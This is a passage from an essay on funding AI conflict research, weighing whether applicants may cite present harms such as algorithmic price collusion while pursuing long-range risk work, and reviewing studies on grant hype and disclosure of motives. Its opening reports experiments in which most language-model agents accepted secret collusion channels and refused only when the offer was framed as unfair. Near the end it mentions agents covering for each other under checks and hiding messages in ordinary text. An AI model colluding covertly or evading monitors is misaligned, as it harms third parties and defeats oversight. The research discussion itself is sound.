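The evidence contradicts the claim about collusion. Language models in pricing experiments had already kept prices high without communicating, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that even a small open model with 7 billion parameters produced this effect.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether models would join a secret alliance. Four agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which they shared an orchard and a polluted river. The researchers offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them, and said that this would be unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time.

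The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Claude always accepted the channel and accepted the hints about half the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. The critics were therefore right that a change of wording can reverse a model's behaviour, but wrong to treat this as a reason to think models cannot collude. Other players get little protection from an agent that refuses an unfair advantage only when it is described as cheating.

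The critics could answer that Zeng and Rudzicz gave the models a scenario with collusion built in. That answer works less well for the pricing experiments, where the agents were told to make money and nothing suggested that they cooperate. The pricing experiments do not establish whether the agents "wanted" to collude, which matters for predicting what more advanced systems will do.

The claim about long plans is also out of date. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that the estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. For research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 13%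 on their own in March and 35% in October.

Models remain weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These measurements also don't show whether a model could hide an aim of its own for weeks, because the models were doing work people had assigned them.

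The critics' complaint about labels still holds, because it does not depend on current models being weak. If anything, companies have more reason to pay for monitoring as their agents become more capable. A donor can ask whether a company would fund a given project anyway. By this test, much AI conflict research is a good use of donations, because a company profits when its agent wins a good deal for a customer but bears only part of the loss when its agent and a rival's agent ruin each other. A project that helps one company's agents divide up a task is a worse use, because the company would want it for its product.

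### Who gets the wrong idea, and who pays for it

| Practice | Claim | Actual work | Who gets the wrong idea | Who loses money or attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company advertises safety it does not deliver | Safety comes first | The company keeps the rules that cost it little | Customers, regulators, new staff | More careful companies, and people the product harms |
| A developer reports capability as safety | A higher score means a safer model | The model becomes more capable in general | Funders and readers of the results | Research on problems that more capable models will still have |
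| Researchers present product safety as existential-risk work | The project helps to prevent catastrophe | They make current products safer | Donors who fear catastrophe, and perhaps the researchers | Long-range research that no company would fund |
| Researchers put a near-term label on long-range work | The project will reduce a present harm | They study conflict between future systems | Officials and the public | Projects that would reduce the present harm, and the people it affects |

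In the last two rows, the label names the concern of the people who lose out. Donors who fear catastrophe pay for product testing because it is labelled as work on their concern, and an agency that wants cheaper petrol pays for research on threats for the same reason. The long-range research may be more valuable overall, but the drivers who overpay for petrol did not agree to fund it.

A near-term label can also create the false sense of security that *Beware safety-washing* describes. An agency that believes it has funded a remedy for high prices may delay a stricter investigation of pricing software. If prices then stay high, it may conclude that research on interacting AI systems has failed, even if the research group did what it privately intended.

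### What each side says the other is taking

People who work on present harms from AI, such as biased decisions and fake images, have argued for years with people who fear it could cause extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply to critics of the focus on extinction, recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An article in *Scientific American* complained that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics heavily funded by industry, and called many of the resulting papers junk science.

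Neither was about AI conflict research, and both objected to people who talk about catastrophe, not to people who keep quiet about it. But someone who shares their concerns could make a sharper complaint about dual justification, which is that long-range researchers treat overcharged customers as a lesser problem, cite them when applying for money, and then spend the money on something else. This would be a fair description of the group with the petrol prices, but it is much less fair to the field's main organisations, whose published documents mostly give future risks as the reason for the work.

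People who worry about catastrophe make the opposite complaint. The critics of early 2026 thought that the case for superintelligent AI being dangerous was already strong, and that adding weak evidence from current models made it easier to dismiss. People who hear too many warnings about today's systems may also ignore a later one that matters. For AI conflict research, the danger is that an official who hears about war between AI systems in a presentation on petrol prices will mistake it for a competition law problem. She might then reasonably reject the research because her country already has a competition authority.

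Both sides also tend to assume that attention or money spent on one concern is lost to the other, though whether this is true is partly an empirical question.

### Does one concern take resources from the other?

The best experimental evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

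Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The existential items raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These items did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Whatever people had read, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

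One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction, as people who read the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the existential items slightly raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm.

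*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in concluding from this that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and AI policy, but nobody had to divide a research budget. Funding work on two problems is harder than worrying about both, because money spent on one can't be spent on the other.

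The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. Dual justification depends on influence in the opposite direction, because an applicant who opens with petrol prices is using a present harm to win support for work on a future one.

There is less evidence about funding. Public interest in existential risk rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and several open letters and warnings. If this had diverted money from work on present harms, organisations doing that work should have found it harder to raise funds. The Ford Foundation's grants suggest that at least two did not. In 2021, the foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, and the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave the League another $1.33 million over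 three years and the Institute another $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

These figures make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but they do not rule out displacement. ChatGPT had made every kind of AI research more prominent, so funding for work on present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations can also take many months to change what they fund, and the grant data do not cover the period after 2023.

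Government attention was mixed in the same year. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the other harms.

A present incident can also bring more resources to safety research. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after it responded to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in July. The company does not say how its researchers divided that time between present problems and catastrophic ones, so it is unclear which kind of work grew.

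None of this evidence covers AI conflict research specifically, and totals for a whole field can hide what happens within a single funding round. Suppose the agency has $2 million for projects that lower prices, enough for four grants of $500,000. If the group comes fourth because the official overestimated its effect on petrol prices, the fifth-placed project gets nothing, however much is spent on AI elsewhere. That project might be the software that detects collusion. A donor such as Macroscopic would probably never have funded the software, so drivers would have lost nothing if the group's $500,000 had come from that donor instead.

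## Pressure on grant applicants, and how people react to disclosed motives

When an agency can fund only four projects, every applicant, including the group that cites petrol prices, has a reason to promise a little more than the others. Researchers have studied how competition for grants affects applications in medicine, the natural sciences and the humanities. Nobody seems to have studied this in AI safety, let alone in AI conflict research, so conclusions about this field have to rest on analogy with those other fields.

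### Promising benefits

Funders in Britain and Australia have asked applicants to describe the social and economic benefits they expect from their research. Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, examined what 50 academics in the two countries thought about writing these "pathway to impact" statements. They conclude that intense competition produces "impact sensationalism", and that academics sacrifice some of their integrity when they sell the non-academic benefits of their work.

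An impact statement in a grant application is much like the page on which the group cites petrol prices. Applicants have to name a public benefit years before anyone can know whether there will be one, and those who admit they don't know may lose to those who sound sure. Evidence from fifty academics can show that people inside the system recognise this problem, but not how many applications exaggerate. It is also weak evidence about hidden moral aims, because a historian who inflates the economic value of a project is more likely to be hiding curiosity than a fear of astronomical suffering.

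The wording of applications has also become more promotional. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. They identified 139 adjectives that a writer could delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information, and 130 of them became more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

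"Important" and "major" became rarer over this period, while "critical" and "key" became much more common. Applicants seem to have switched to stronger words once everyone was calling their research important. The NIH may have contributed to this by telling reviewers to score proposals on significance and innovation.

Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications to compare, so they could not tell whether the adjectives helped anyone win a grant. They also measured how strongly applicants put their reasons, not whether the reasons were the real ones. An applicant who calls a need "dire" exaggerates, whereas the group with the petrol prices gives a reason that did not decide its choice of topic. A count of adjectives would miss this if the group wrote in sober language.

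### Do promotional words win grants?

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, did study rejected applications as well as funded ones. They obtained 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 that researchers at one leading American university had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They used the same list of 139 words to calculate what share of each proposal's words was promotional, and compared this with the funding decision, adjusting for the applicant's publications, past grants, age and gender, among other things.

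At the Danish foundation, one percentage point more promotional language was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. The average proposal had 2,859 words, so one point is about 29 words such as "unique" or "revolutionary". For a proposal with the median amount of promotion, adding that many would raise the estimated chance of funding from about 15% to 20%. If the words themselves caused the difference, adding them to a $500,000 application would increase its expected funding by about $27,000.

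Promotional language may not have caused proposals to be funded. Proposals with more of it also tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, judging by their reference lists, so some applicants may have called their work novel because it was. Peng and colleagues think such language can help reviewers see the merits of a new idea. But, oddly, their measure of novelty did not itself predict which proposals the Danish foundation funded.

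Qiu and others reported a similar association between promotional language and funding in biomedical research in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024). According to Healio's *Women less likely to use promotional language in research grant applications* (2024), the odds of success rose by about half at both the NIH and the Danish foundation. Applicants who asked for the most money also used more promotional words than those who asked for the least. The Danish proposals came from the same foundation and years as before, so this is not really an independent confirmation. The researchers say they do not know whether or how the language affects funding.

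For AI conflict research, this work is useful mainly because it records decisions by real funders. Those funders did not obviously punish applicants for overselling. But nobody in these studies checked whether the promised benefits arrived, or whether the applicants cared about them.

### Changing the project to suit the funder

Applicants can also change the research itself. In 2018, Meirmans asked small groups of researchers how competitive funding affects science (*How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, 2024). Half the groups met in the Netherlands, where 20–30% of applications succeeded, and half in Switzerland, where 50–60% did. Participants typed their answers anonymously into shared software before discussing them. The analysis covers 317 comments from 53 people.

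Of these comments, 27 were about sloppy science or misconduct, but far more were about how funding influences what researchers do. Eighteen described researchers fitting their ideas, topics and methods to what they thought would get funded, and 15 said that fashionable or "sexy" proposals did better. People in both countries mentioned such tailoring, even though Swiss applicants succeeded about twice as often. Less competition may therefore not be enough to stop it.

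The remark closest to the petrol price case came from a junior medical researcher in the Netherlands, who wrote that people may apply for large projects to generate income and spend only a small part of it on the basic research that interests them. Such applicants get the money for the stated reason but spend some of it according to their operative reason. This is only one person's remark, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

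The participants did not seem to consider such behaviour cheating. One natural scientist wrote that "surely no one does exactly what is in the grant, right?" When a colleague suggested that researchers might understandably tweak their results to secure funding, others in the session objected, and one preferred the term "strategic behaviour" for what the system encourages. If this attitude is widespread, a group could open its application with petrol prices and feel that it had merely followed custom, but a government official who had never worked in research might not know that custom.

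Tailoring can also make a near-term reason true. Suppose the group redesigned its experiments so that they really were likely to lower prices. The official would get what she paid for, but the research into threats would lose out. Several of Meirmans's participants complained of similar losses. They also said that grants lasting three to five years make it hard to pursue questions that take longer. Anyone studying conflicts between systems that do not exist yet would recognize that difficulty.

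The sessions included no separate group of computer scientists. Applicants in AI conflict research are tempted to overstate different things depending on the funder. Those applying to specialist donors are tempted to overstate a project's relevance to catastrophe rather than to prices.

Language models may be adding to the pressure to sound familiar. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (August 2026) reported that proposals written with AI assistance tended to resemble what the agency had already funded. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* says the researchers used confidential submissions from two American universities and all publicly released NIH and NSF awards from 2021 to 2025. The study did not examine motives, but an applicant who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph about s-risks could plausibly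 get back one about consumer protection, and the unusual reason would be lost without anyone deciding to hide it.

### What happens when scientists state their values

The group could correct the official's misunderstanding by telling her why it chose the topic, but it may fear losing the grant. There are no experiments on how grant officials react to applicants who disclose a concern about s-risks, but there are some on how the public reacts to scientists who disclose their values.

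Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, showed American participants a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics that may harm health. The slide had six versions. Spence said that economic growth should be a national priority, said that public health should be one, or mentioned no values, and concluded either that BPA harms people or that it does not. A second experiment used the same design, but had Spence recommend stronger or weaker regulation. The experiments had 494 and 482 participants.

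Stating a value never increased Spence's credibility significantly, even among people who shared it. In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when Spence favoured growth, and by 0.46 when Spence favoured public health. In the second, only the statement about growth clearly affected trust, which fell by 1.05. Participants apparently accepted the role of values more readily in a recommendation than in an assessment of the evidence.

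Trust also depended on Spence's conclusion. Among participants who put public health first, trust fell by 1.64 points when Spence favoured growth and declared BPA harmless. But when the conclusion did not suit the stated value, Spence often remained credible. Participants may have reasoned that a scientist who says something inconvenient is less likely to be biased. Even participants who put health first lost trust when Spence stated the same priority and then found that BPA was harmful.

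A replication of the first experiment, run in October 2021 with 988 participants, did not find this penalty for openness. Scientists who stated a value scored 0.12 points lower for trustworthiness, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who favoured public health scored about 0.6 points higher than those who favoured growth, but whether participants shared the scientist's value made no detectable difference. When the replicators reanalysed the original data, they found the penalty but no clear effect of shared values. They suspect that the first team had split its sample into groups too small to test for that effect.

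The cause is unclear, but the replicators suggest that the penalty may have disappeared because people got used to scientists talking about public health during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their result deserves more weight because their sample was larger and their test more efficient, although few of their participants were conservative.

If the content of a value matters more than the act of stating it, the group's prospects depend on how its concern sounds to the official. She might find preventing extreme suffering admirable, like protecting public health, or bizarre, because the suffering would happen in a distant future and involve minds that do not exist. Dr. Spence's two values were ordinary political priorities, so neither experiment shows how people react to an unfamiliar one.

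People react badly to some kinds of openness. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political views. Politically neutral academics were rated the most credible, and those who posted stronger opinions were rated less credible, especially by people with opposing politics. *Public perception of scientists* also found that people generally preferred neutral scientific advisers, but both Democrats and Republicans were drawn to scientists from their own party. By contrast, *The effects of self-disclosure and gender* (2024), an experiment with 734 people, concluded that a climate scientist's personal or political disclosures were unlikely to change their credibility much.

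Concern about s-risks isn't partisan, but an official who has followed the dispute between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction might still assign the group to one side. Mentioning catastrophe probably won't make her stop caring about prices if she resembles the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, who mostly stayed worried about immediate harms, but it could still change how she sees the group.

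### Admitting the limits of a project

The group could instead say nothing about its motives and admit that it does not expect to lower petrol prices. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies relevant to such admissions, with 2,034 participants in total. Intellectual humility means being aware that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong.

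Readers trusted a scientist more when an article described the scientist as humble than when it described the same scientist as overconfident. In one of the experiments, the average trustworthiness rating was 6.43 out of 7 for the humble scientist, 5.62 for the overconfident one and 6.17 when the article mentioned neither trait. Most of the difference came from overconfidence lowering trust.

The fifth study tested different things scientists could say. A sample of 679 people, matched to the American census, read one of four interviews with a scientist about the benefits of taking a break from social media. In one, the scientist was personally humble, for instance about having changed their mind. In two others, the scientist explained the limits of either the methods or the results. The fourth was a neutral comparison. Belief in the research was 5.39 out of 7 after the neutral interview and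 5.32 after the personally humble one, but 5.02 after the interview about limits of the methods and 4.89 after the one about limits of the results. None of the interviews significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the scientist was.

Koetke and colleagues describe the two drops as backfiring. That description is fair for a scientist with a sound result, but it would be wrong for the group, because the official's belief in cheaper petrol is false and the admission is meant to weaken it.

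### When a company admits that it wants to make money

The experiments on values compare a scientist who states a value with one who says nothing. They don't include a scientist who gives one reason while having another. Marketing researchers have come closer to studying that situation.

Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier studied how consumers respond when a company benefits from promoting a good cause. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* gives the example of a sports shoe maker that encourages young people to play sport, which may do some good and may also sell shoes. The 160 students in the research did not object to the company having a selfish motive. They thought least of it when its own benefit was obvious and it claimed to be acting purely for the public. Acknowledging the benefit could prevent this reaction.

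But students who had not thought about the profit motive responded very well to the purely altruistic message. The article therefore says that a company should be open with people likely to question its motives, but that with everyone else it does slightly better to mention only the social benefits.

This advice is uncomfortable to apply to the group. A specialist donor already knows about s-risks and would be suspicious of an application entirely about petrol. The official has never heard of them, so she is like the students who accepted the altruistic message. If she responds as they did, the group would benefit from not mentioning s-risks to her, even though she is the one who would be misled.

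The comparison between a company and a research group has limits. A company seeks profit for itself, while a researcher who wants to prevent extreme suffering is trying to help others, which the official might forgive more easily. But a company gets credit for an unflattering admission when it says it wants to make money, whereas a researcher who admits to worrying about all future suffering may just sound self-important.

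The moral motive could be more troubling than the selfish one in one respect. The shoe company makes money only if young people take up sport, so it has a selfish reason to make the programme work. The group's moral aim gives it no such reason to lower petrol prices, so the official may admire the group's concern but still not want to fund its work.

### Being found out later

The students Forehand and Grier studied either thought about the hidden motive or did not. The official might learn of the hidden motive only after awarding the grant, and studying that change would require experiments that follow people over time.

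Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed 204 American students for four weeks. They used real front groups, organisations whose names suggest a public cause but whose corporate sponsors want something different. One was Citizens for Better Medicare, which opposed federal control of drug prices and whose sponsors included the drug company Merck. In the first week, the students gave their opinions. In the second, some read a general warning about front groups and the others read an unrelated article. In the third, they all read a press release from a front group, and in the fourth, a news story revealing who was behind it.

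The press release made students less supportive of government action and improved their opinions of the front group. Opinions of the sponsor did not improve, since nobody knew it was involved. After the news story, the front group's gains disappeared and opinions of the sponsor fell. The warning in the second week partly protected students from the press release's influence.

The same people first didn't know who the sponsor was and then found out, which makes this a rare test of both. However, no students learned the sponsor's identity at the beginning, so the experiment doesn't show whether early disclosure would have been better for the sponsor. The front groups were also more deceptive than the group with the petrol prices, because they opposed the policies that their names seemed to support, whereas that group has nothing against cheaper petrol.

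Research on people who use AI in their work offers a more direct comparison. *The transparency dilemma* reports 13 studies in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and however they phrased it. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Oliver Schilke, one of the researchers, calls this the worst possible outcome for trust.

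Here is how the evidence divides among the three situations.

| What people could hide or disclose | Disclosed at the start | Never found out | Found out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist's values | Less trust, or no change | Not tested as concealment | Not tested |
| A company's profit motive | Less scepticism among people who suspect it | Good response from people who do not suspect it | Not tested |
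| A front group's sponsor | Not tested | The front group gains | The gains vanish and the sponsor loses |
| Use of AI | Less trust | More trust than after disclosure | Least trust |

Only the last row covers all three, and it concerns using AI to write something, which is not a motive. If the same order holds for motives, a calculating applicant would weigh the trust lost by disclosing against the chance of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that the official's trust in the group is 5 out of 7 if she never learns about s-risks, 4.5 if the group tells her at the start, and 3 if she learns from a newspaper. If the chance of exposure is q, her average trust when the group stays silent is 5 − 2q, which is above 4.5 only when q is below 25%. A 10% chance of exposure each year comes to about 27% over a three-year grant, so the group would do slightly better to tell her.

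The real chance could be much higher. Members of the group may have written about s-risks under their own names, and the Center on Long-Term Risk cites s-risks as its motive in the preface to a public agenda. An official would only need to search for an applicant's earlier work.

### Confessing before someone else does

If the group has already sent its application, it can still write to the official before a journalist does. Psychologists call this "stealing thunder". *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* cites research showing that people who confess a transgression first keep more of their credibility than people whom others expose. Its own experiments suggest that people also benefit from explaining why they are confessing or how they realised their mistake. The group might explain that it noticed the problem when a colleague read the first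 page and expected the research to make petrol cheaper.

*Softening the blow* (2014) compared companies that revealed negative information about themselves with companies whose bad news came from a third party. Disclosing first helped companies with a poor reputation considerably, but made no difference for companies with a good one. A respected university group might therefore gain less from an early letter than the other experiments suggest, although the official could at least act on the information sooner.

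These studies mostly concern wrongdoing or bad news. A group that explains its motive in the original application is disclosing neither, so the experiments on stealing thunder provide little evidence of how the official would respond.

### Costs for everyone else in the field

Exposing one group may also reduce trust in others that had nothing to do with it. *Poisoning the Well* describes two survey experiments in which a local campaign organisation turned out to be a front for a company or a think tank. In both, participants lost trust in campaign organisations generally. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports a similar effect among Donald Trump's supporters. When told that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president, they lost trust in American scientists as a whole, though much less than they lost in *Nature*.

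AI conflict research is a small field with a few shared funders, so an official who felt deceived by one group might well distrust the next applicant. Suppose that exposing one group's silence about its motives also lowers trust in ten other groups by 0.1 points each. Counting those losses, silence is worth the risk only if the chance of exposure is below one in six, instead of one in four. But the silent group gets all of the benefit and bears only part of the loss, so it may take a risk that the other groups would want it to avoid.

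### Would a professional funder react the same way?

The participants in these experiments were students, paid online volunteers, other members of the public and some journalists. None of the experiments had professional funders judge a proposal. The studies of promotional language do record professional funders' decisions, but those studies didn't vary the applicants' motives or reveal a hidden one.

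A professional grantmaker may be harder to mislead because she can question applicants, send the proposal to outside experts and compare it with others. She also has to think about why applicants say what they say. In Forehand and Grier's experiment, scepticism hurt people's opinion of a company most when they considered its motives before judging it, so an application that gives only public-spirited motives might do worse with her than with a student.

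She may also care less if, as a reviewer, she has read hundreds of impact statements, because she could assume that every applicant exaggerates and ignore the petrol prices. The group would then gain little by including them. An official new to research funding is more likely to take them at face value and to be angry when she finds out.

A funding agency can also respond to exposure in more ways than a student in an experiment, who can only give a lower score. It can refuse to renew a grant, demand a report on what the money achieved or change its forms for everybody. It also has to explain its decisions to others, so an official who privately forgave the group might still have to act. In the 2019 dispute over communication guidelines, publishing the documents reassured at least one critic, which gives some reason to think that late openness helps, though that critic was commenting on a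 forum and had no budget to defend.

A funding agency could test much of this with its own reviewers. It could show some of them a proposal that mentions only petrol prices, show others a version that also explains the concern about future threats, and ask how much funding the proposal deserves. Some of the first group would then read a newspaper article about the research group's motives and score the proposal again. The agency would have to deceive its reviewers briefly, so it should explain the experiment afterwards.

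## When giving both reasons is honest

An agency that ran this experiment would learn how disclosure changes its reviewers' scores, but it would still have to decide what applicants should disclose. Three invented proposals show how the answer varies.

- **The detector** is software for spotting collusion between pricing programs in online markets. Its team applies to a competition authority and also to the Cooperative AI Foundation.
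- **The agreement test** makes AI agents from different developers negotiate with each other and measures how often they reach a deal. Its team asks a government agency for $300,000.
- **The threat theory** is a mathematical study of when superintelligent systems would threaten each other. Its application opens with a price-fixing case.

### Trust with good reasons behind it

In *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2024) distinguishes trust from warranted trust. People have warranted trust in an expert when they have good reasons to believe that the expert is competent, follows reliable methods, is honest, and cares about the public or the people the work affects. Trust is unwarranted if people have it only because the expert has hidden something. Intemann calls encouraging such trust "ethically dubious" because it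 uses people as a means to an end.

This changes how to interpret the experiments on disclosure. If an official trusts the agreement team less after learning its real aim, the official may be correcting a level of trust that was too high, and the team can't use the lost trust to justify having kept quiet.

Intemann argues that scientists should at least disclose assumptions that might "reasonably make a foreseeable difference" to how people assess the science or what they decide to support. She does not ask them to reveal every value that influenced their work, and compares them to doctors, who must tell patients the truth but would only confuse them by telling them everything. She is writing about experts who address the public, but the same test is sensible for grant applications, because an official who must decide on a proposal about AI commitments is usually not an expert in them either.

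Research-integrity codes support the same conclusion but don't settle the matter. In *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), ALLEA, the federation of European academies, asks authors to be open about "assumptions and values influencing their research", but that clause covers communication with the public and does not mention grant applications. The British equivalent, *The Concordat to Support Research Integrity* (2025), comes closer to covering them because its expectation of honesty applies "from the presentation of research ideas and goals" onwards. UK CORI's *Concordat to support research integrity relaunch* (2025) set April 2026 as the deadline for organisations to comply with the new version.

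Some funders require applicants to commit to such a code. The University of Amsterdam (2019) told its researchers that all applicants to NWO, the Dutch research council, must declare that they know and comply with the Dutch code, and confirm this again in progress reports. Dutch universities will switch to a revised code on 1 January 2027, according to Omroep Brabant's *Tilburg University volgt nieuwe gedragscode wetenschap*.

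Professional fundraisers have more explicit rules about asking for money. The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) bars fundraisers in the UK from misleading donors, including by "leaving out information". The American Association of Fundraising Professionals' *Code of Ethical Standards* (2024) treats misrepresenting facts "to justify a case for support" as unethical, and the association can expel members who break its standards.

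Few researchers belong to that association, and the British code is not legally binding. It covers universities when they raise money for charitable purposes, including from foundations, but probably not when they apply to a government research agency. For the agreement team, the fundraising codes mostly show what professional fundraisers consider honest.

### Describe the present harm at its true size

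One of the association's examples of misrepresentation is a claim in an appeal that more than 20 homeless runaways are turned back onto the streets every night, when other agencies take them in. A reader would wrongly think that these children sleep outside.

The detector team could make a similar mistake by citing the $359.9 million that landlords agreed to pay American renters. The renters' allegations remain unproven, and the case concerns one company's software rather than separate programs that begin to collude. The German petrol stations are a better example. The team could write that margins rose by about 15% on average after stations adopted pricing software, and add that the economists had to infer which stations had adopted it.

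The Fundraising Regulator requires evidence for "direct claims and implied claims". When the team cites petrol margins, it implies that its software could recognise what raised them, so it needs some evidence for that too.

An applicant usually needs only one figure, with a few words on how researchers got it and on the dispute most likely to change the reader's mind. For the agreement test, there may be no reliable figure. Agents from different developers have failed to cooperate in simulations, but there is no good estimate of how much harm such failures cause. The team can say so and still argue that it would be useful to find out.

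### Do something about the harm

The American association contrasts "Your contribution will save a life" with "You can help save a life." Researchers can seldom honestly make a promise like the first. They need to explain who would use the results and how that would help, but they don't have to guarantee success. They need to show that their project is the best way to reduce the harm only if they claim that it is.

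A competition authority would run the detector on price data and investigate the flagged sellers. This could work, but researchers should admit in the proposal that the authority might find high prices that it has no power to punish without proof of an agreement. Developers could use the results of the agreement test to fix their agents, and regulators could learn what goes wrong before more companies depend on such agents.

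The threat theory has no comparable route to lower prices. Suppose its application begins like this:

> Rent-setting software has cost American tenants hundreds of millions of dollars, and this project will supply the theory we need to prevent such harm from AI systems.

The first half turns a disputed allegation into a fact, and the second promises a benefit that the team has no reason to expect. An honest version would be:

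> This project will develop a theory of when superintelligent AI systems, which do not yet exist, would carry out threats against each other, in the hope of preventing conflicts that could be catastrophic.

The new sentence no longer contains the dual justification. The team could still use the rent case later as an illustration if it added that it does not expect to lower rents, but an example that involves a threat would be better. If the agency may only fund work with present benefits, the team should apply to another funder.

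### Explain the step from the present to the future

ALLEA asks authors to be open about "remaining uncertainties and knowledge gaps". When an applicant gives both reasons, the biggest gap is usually between what today's systems do and what the applicant fears later ones will do.

The detector team has to be careful about which future danger it names. Because collusion is a form of cooperation, a tool for finding it has little obvious bearing on wars between AI systems. It might help people catch advanced agents that cover for each other when someone checks on them, but even this is uncertain, since software that looks for suspicious price patterns may be useless against agents that hide messages in ordinary text. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that detection work could use information theory or tools for examining a model's internals. A detector built on such methods might transfer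 better than one trained only on price data, and the team could say which kind it plans to build.

The agreement team's step depends on whether the failures persist as agents become more capable. The team can partly check this by testing several generations of models from each developer. It should state in the proposal, before testing, that a steep fall in failures, say from 20% with the oldest models to 5% with the newest, would weaken the long-range reason.

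An estimate of the probability of catastrophe would add little, since the team would more or less have to make it up. It would be more useful to list the assumptions the team's argument depends on: that powerful systems will bargain with each other, that some will be able to bind themselves to carrying out threats, and that lessons from today's agents will still apply.

Applicants should also say where their expertise ends. Intemann calls it "expert trespassing" when experts speak with authority on subjects outside their field. A computer scientist may know a great deal about how agents make commitments, but has no special authority on how much weight the agency should give to suffering in the distant future. The official can reject the scientist's judgement about that weight without disputing the science.

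### Tell everyone whose decision depends on the real reason

Arithmetic can help determine whether the official's decision depends on the operative reason. The agreement team might estimate the present benefit of its $300,000 project as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Negotiations a year between agents from different developers | 200,000 |
| Share that fail although both sides could have gained | 2% |
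| Average gain lost in each failure | $400 |
| Total loss a year | $1.6 million |
| Share of the loss that fixes based on the results would prevent | 25% |
| Time by which the project brings those fixes forward | 2 years |
| Benefit if the project succeeds | $800,000 |
| Chance of success | 20% |
| **Expected present benefit** | **$160,000** |

The agency would be paying $300,000 for an expected benefit of $160,000, so the present benefit does not justify the grant. The agency would break even at a 37.5% chance of success. The team may be tempted to raise its estimate to 40%, particularly if it believes the project is worth funding for another reason.

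It has better options. It could cut the project down to the parts that help with present failures, if those parts are worth more than they cost. It could ask the agency for $150,000 and look for a donor who values the long-range work enough to pay the other half. Or it could ask the agency for the full amount and explain that the request is justified only if the long-range benefit is worth at least $140,000.

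If a catastrophic conflict would do $1 trillion of damage, the project would only have to reduce its probability by about 1.4 in ten million to reach that last sum. But nobody can distinguish such a small reduction from no effect, or from a slight increase, since research that makes agents better at bargaining could also make them better at coercion. The official would be relying almost entirely on the team's judgement about the future, and she can't decide whether to do that unless she knows she is being asked to.

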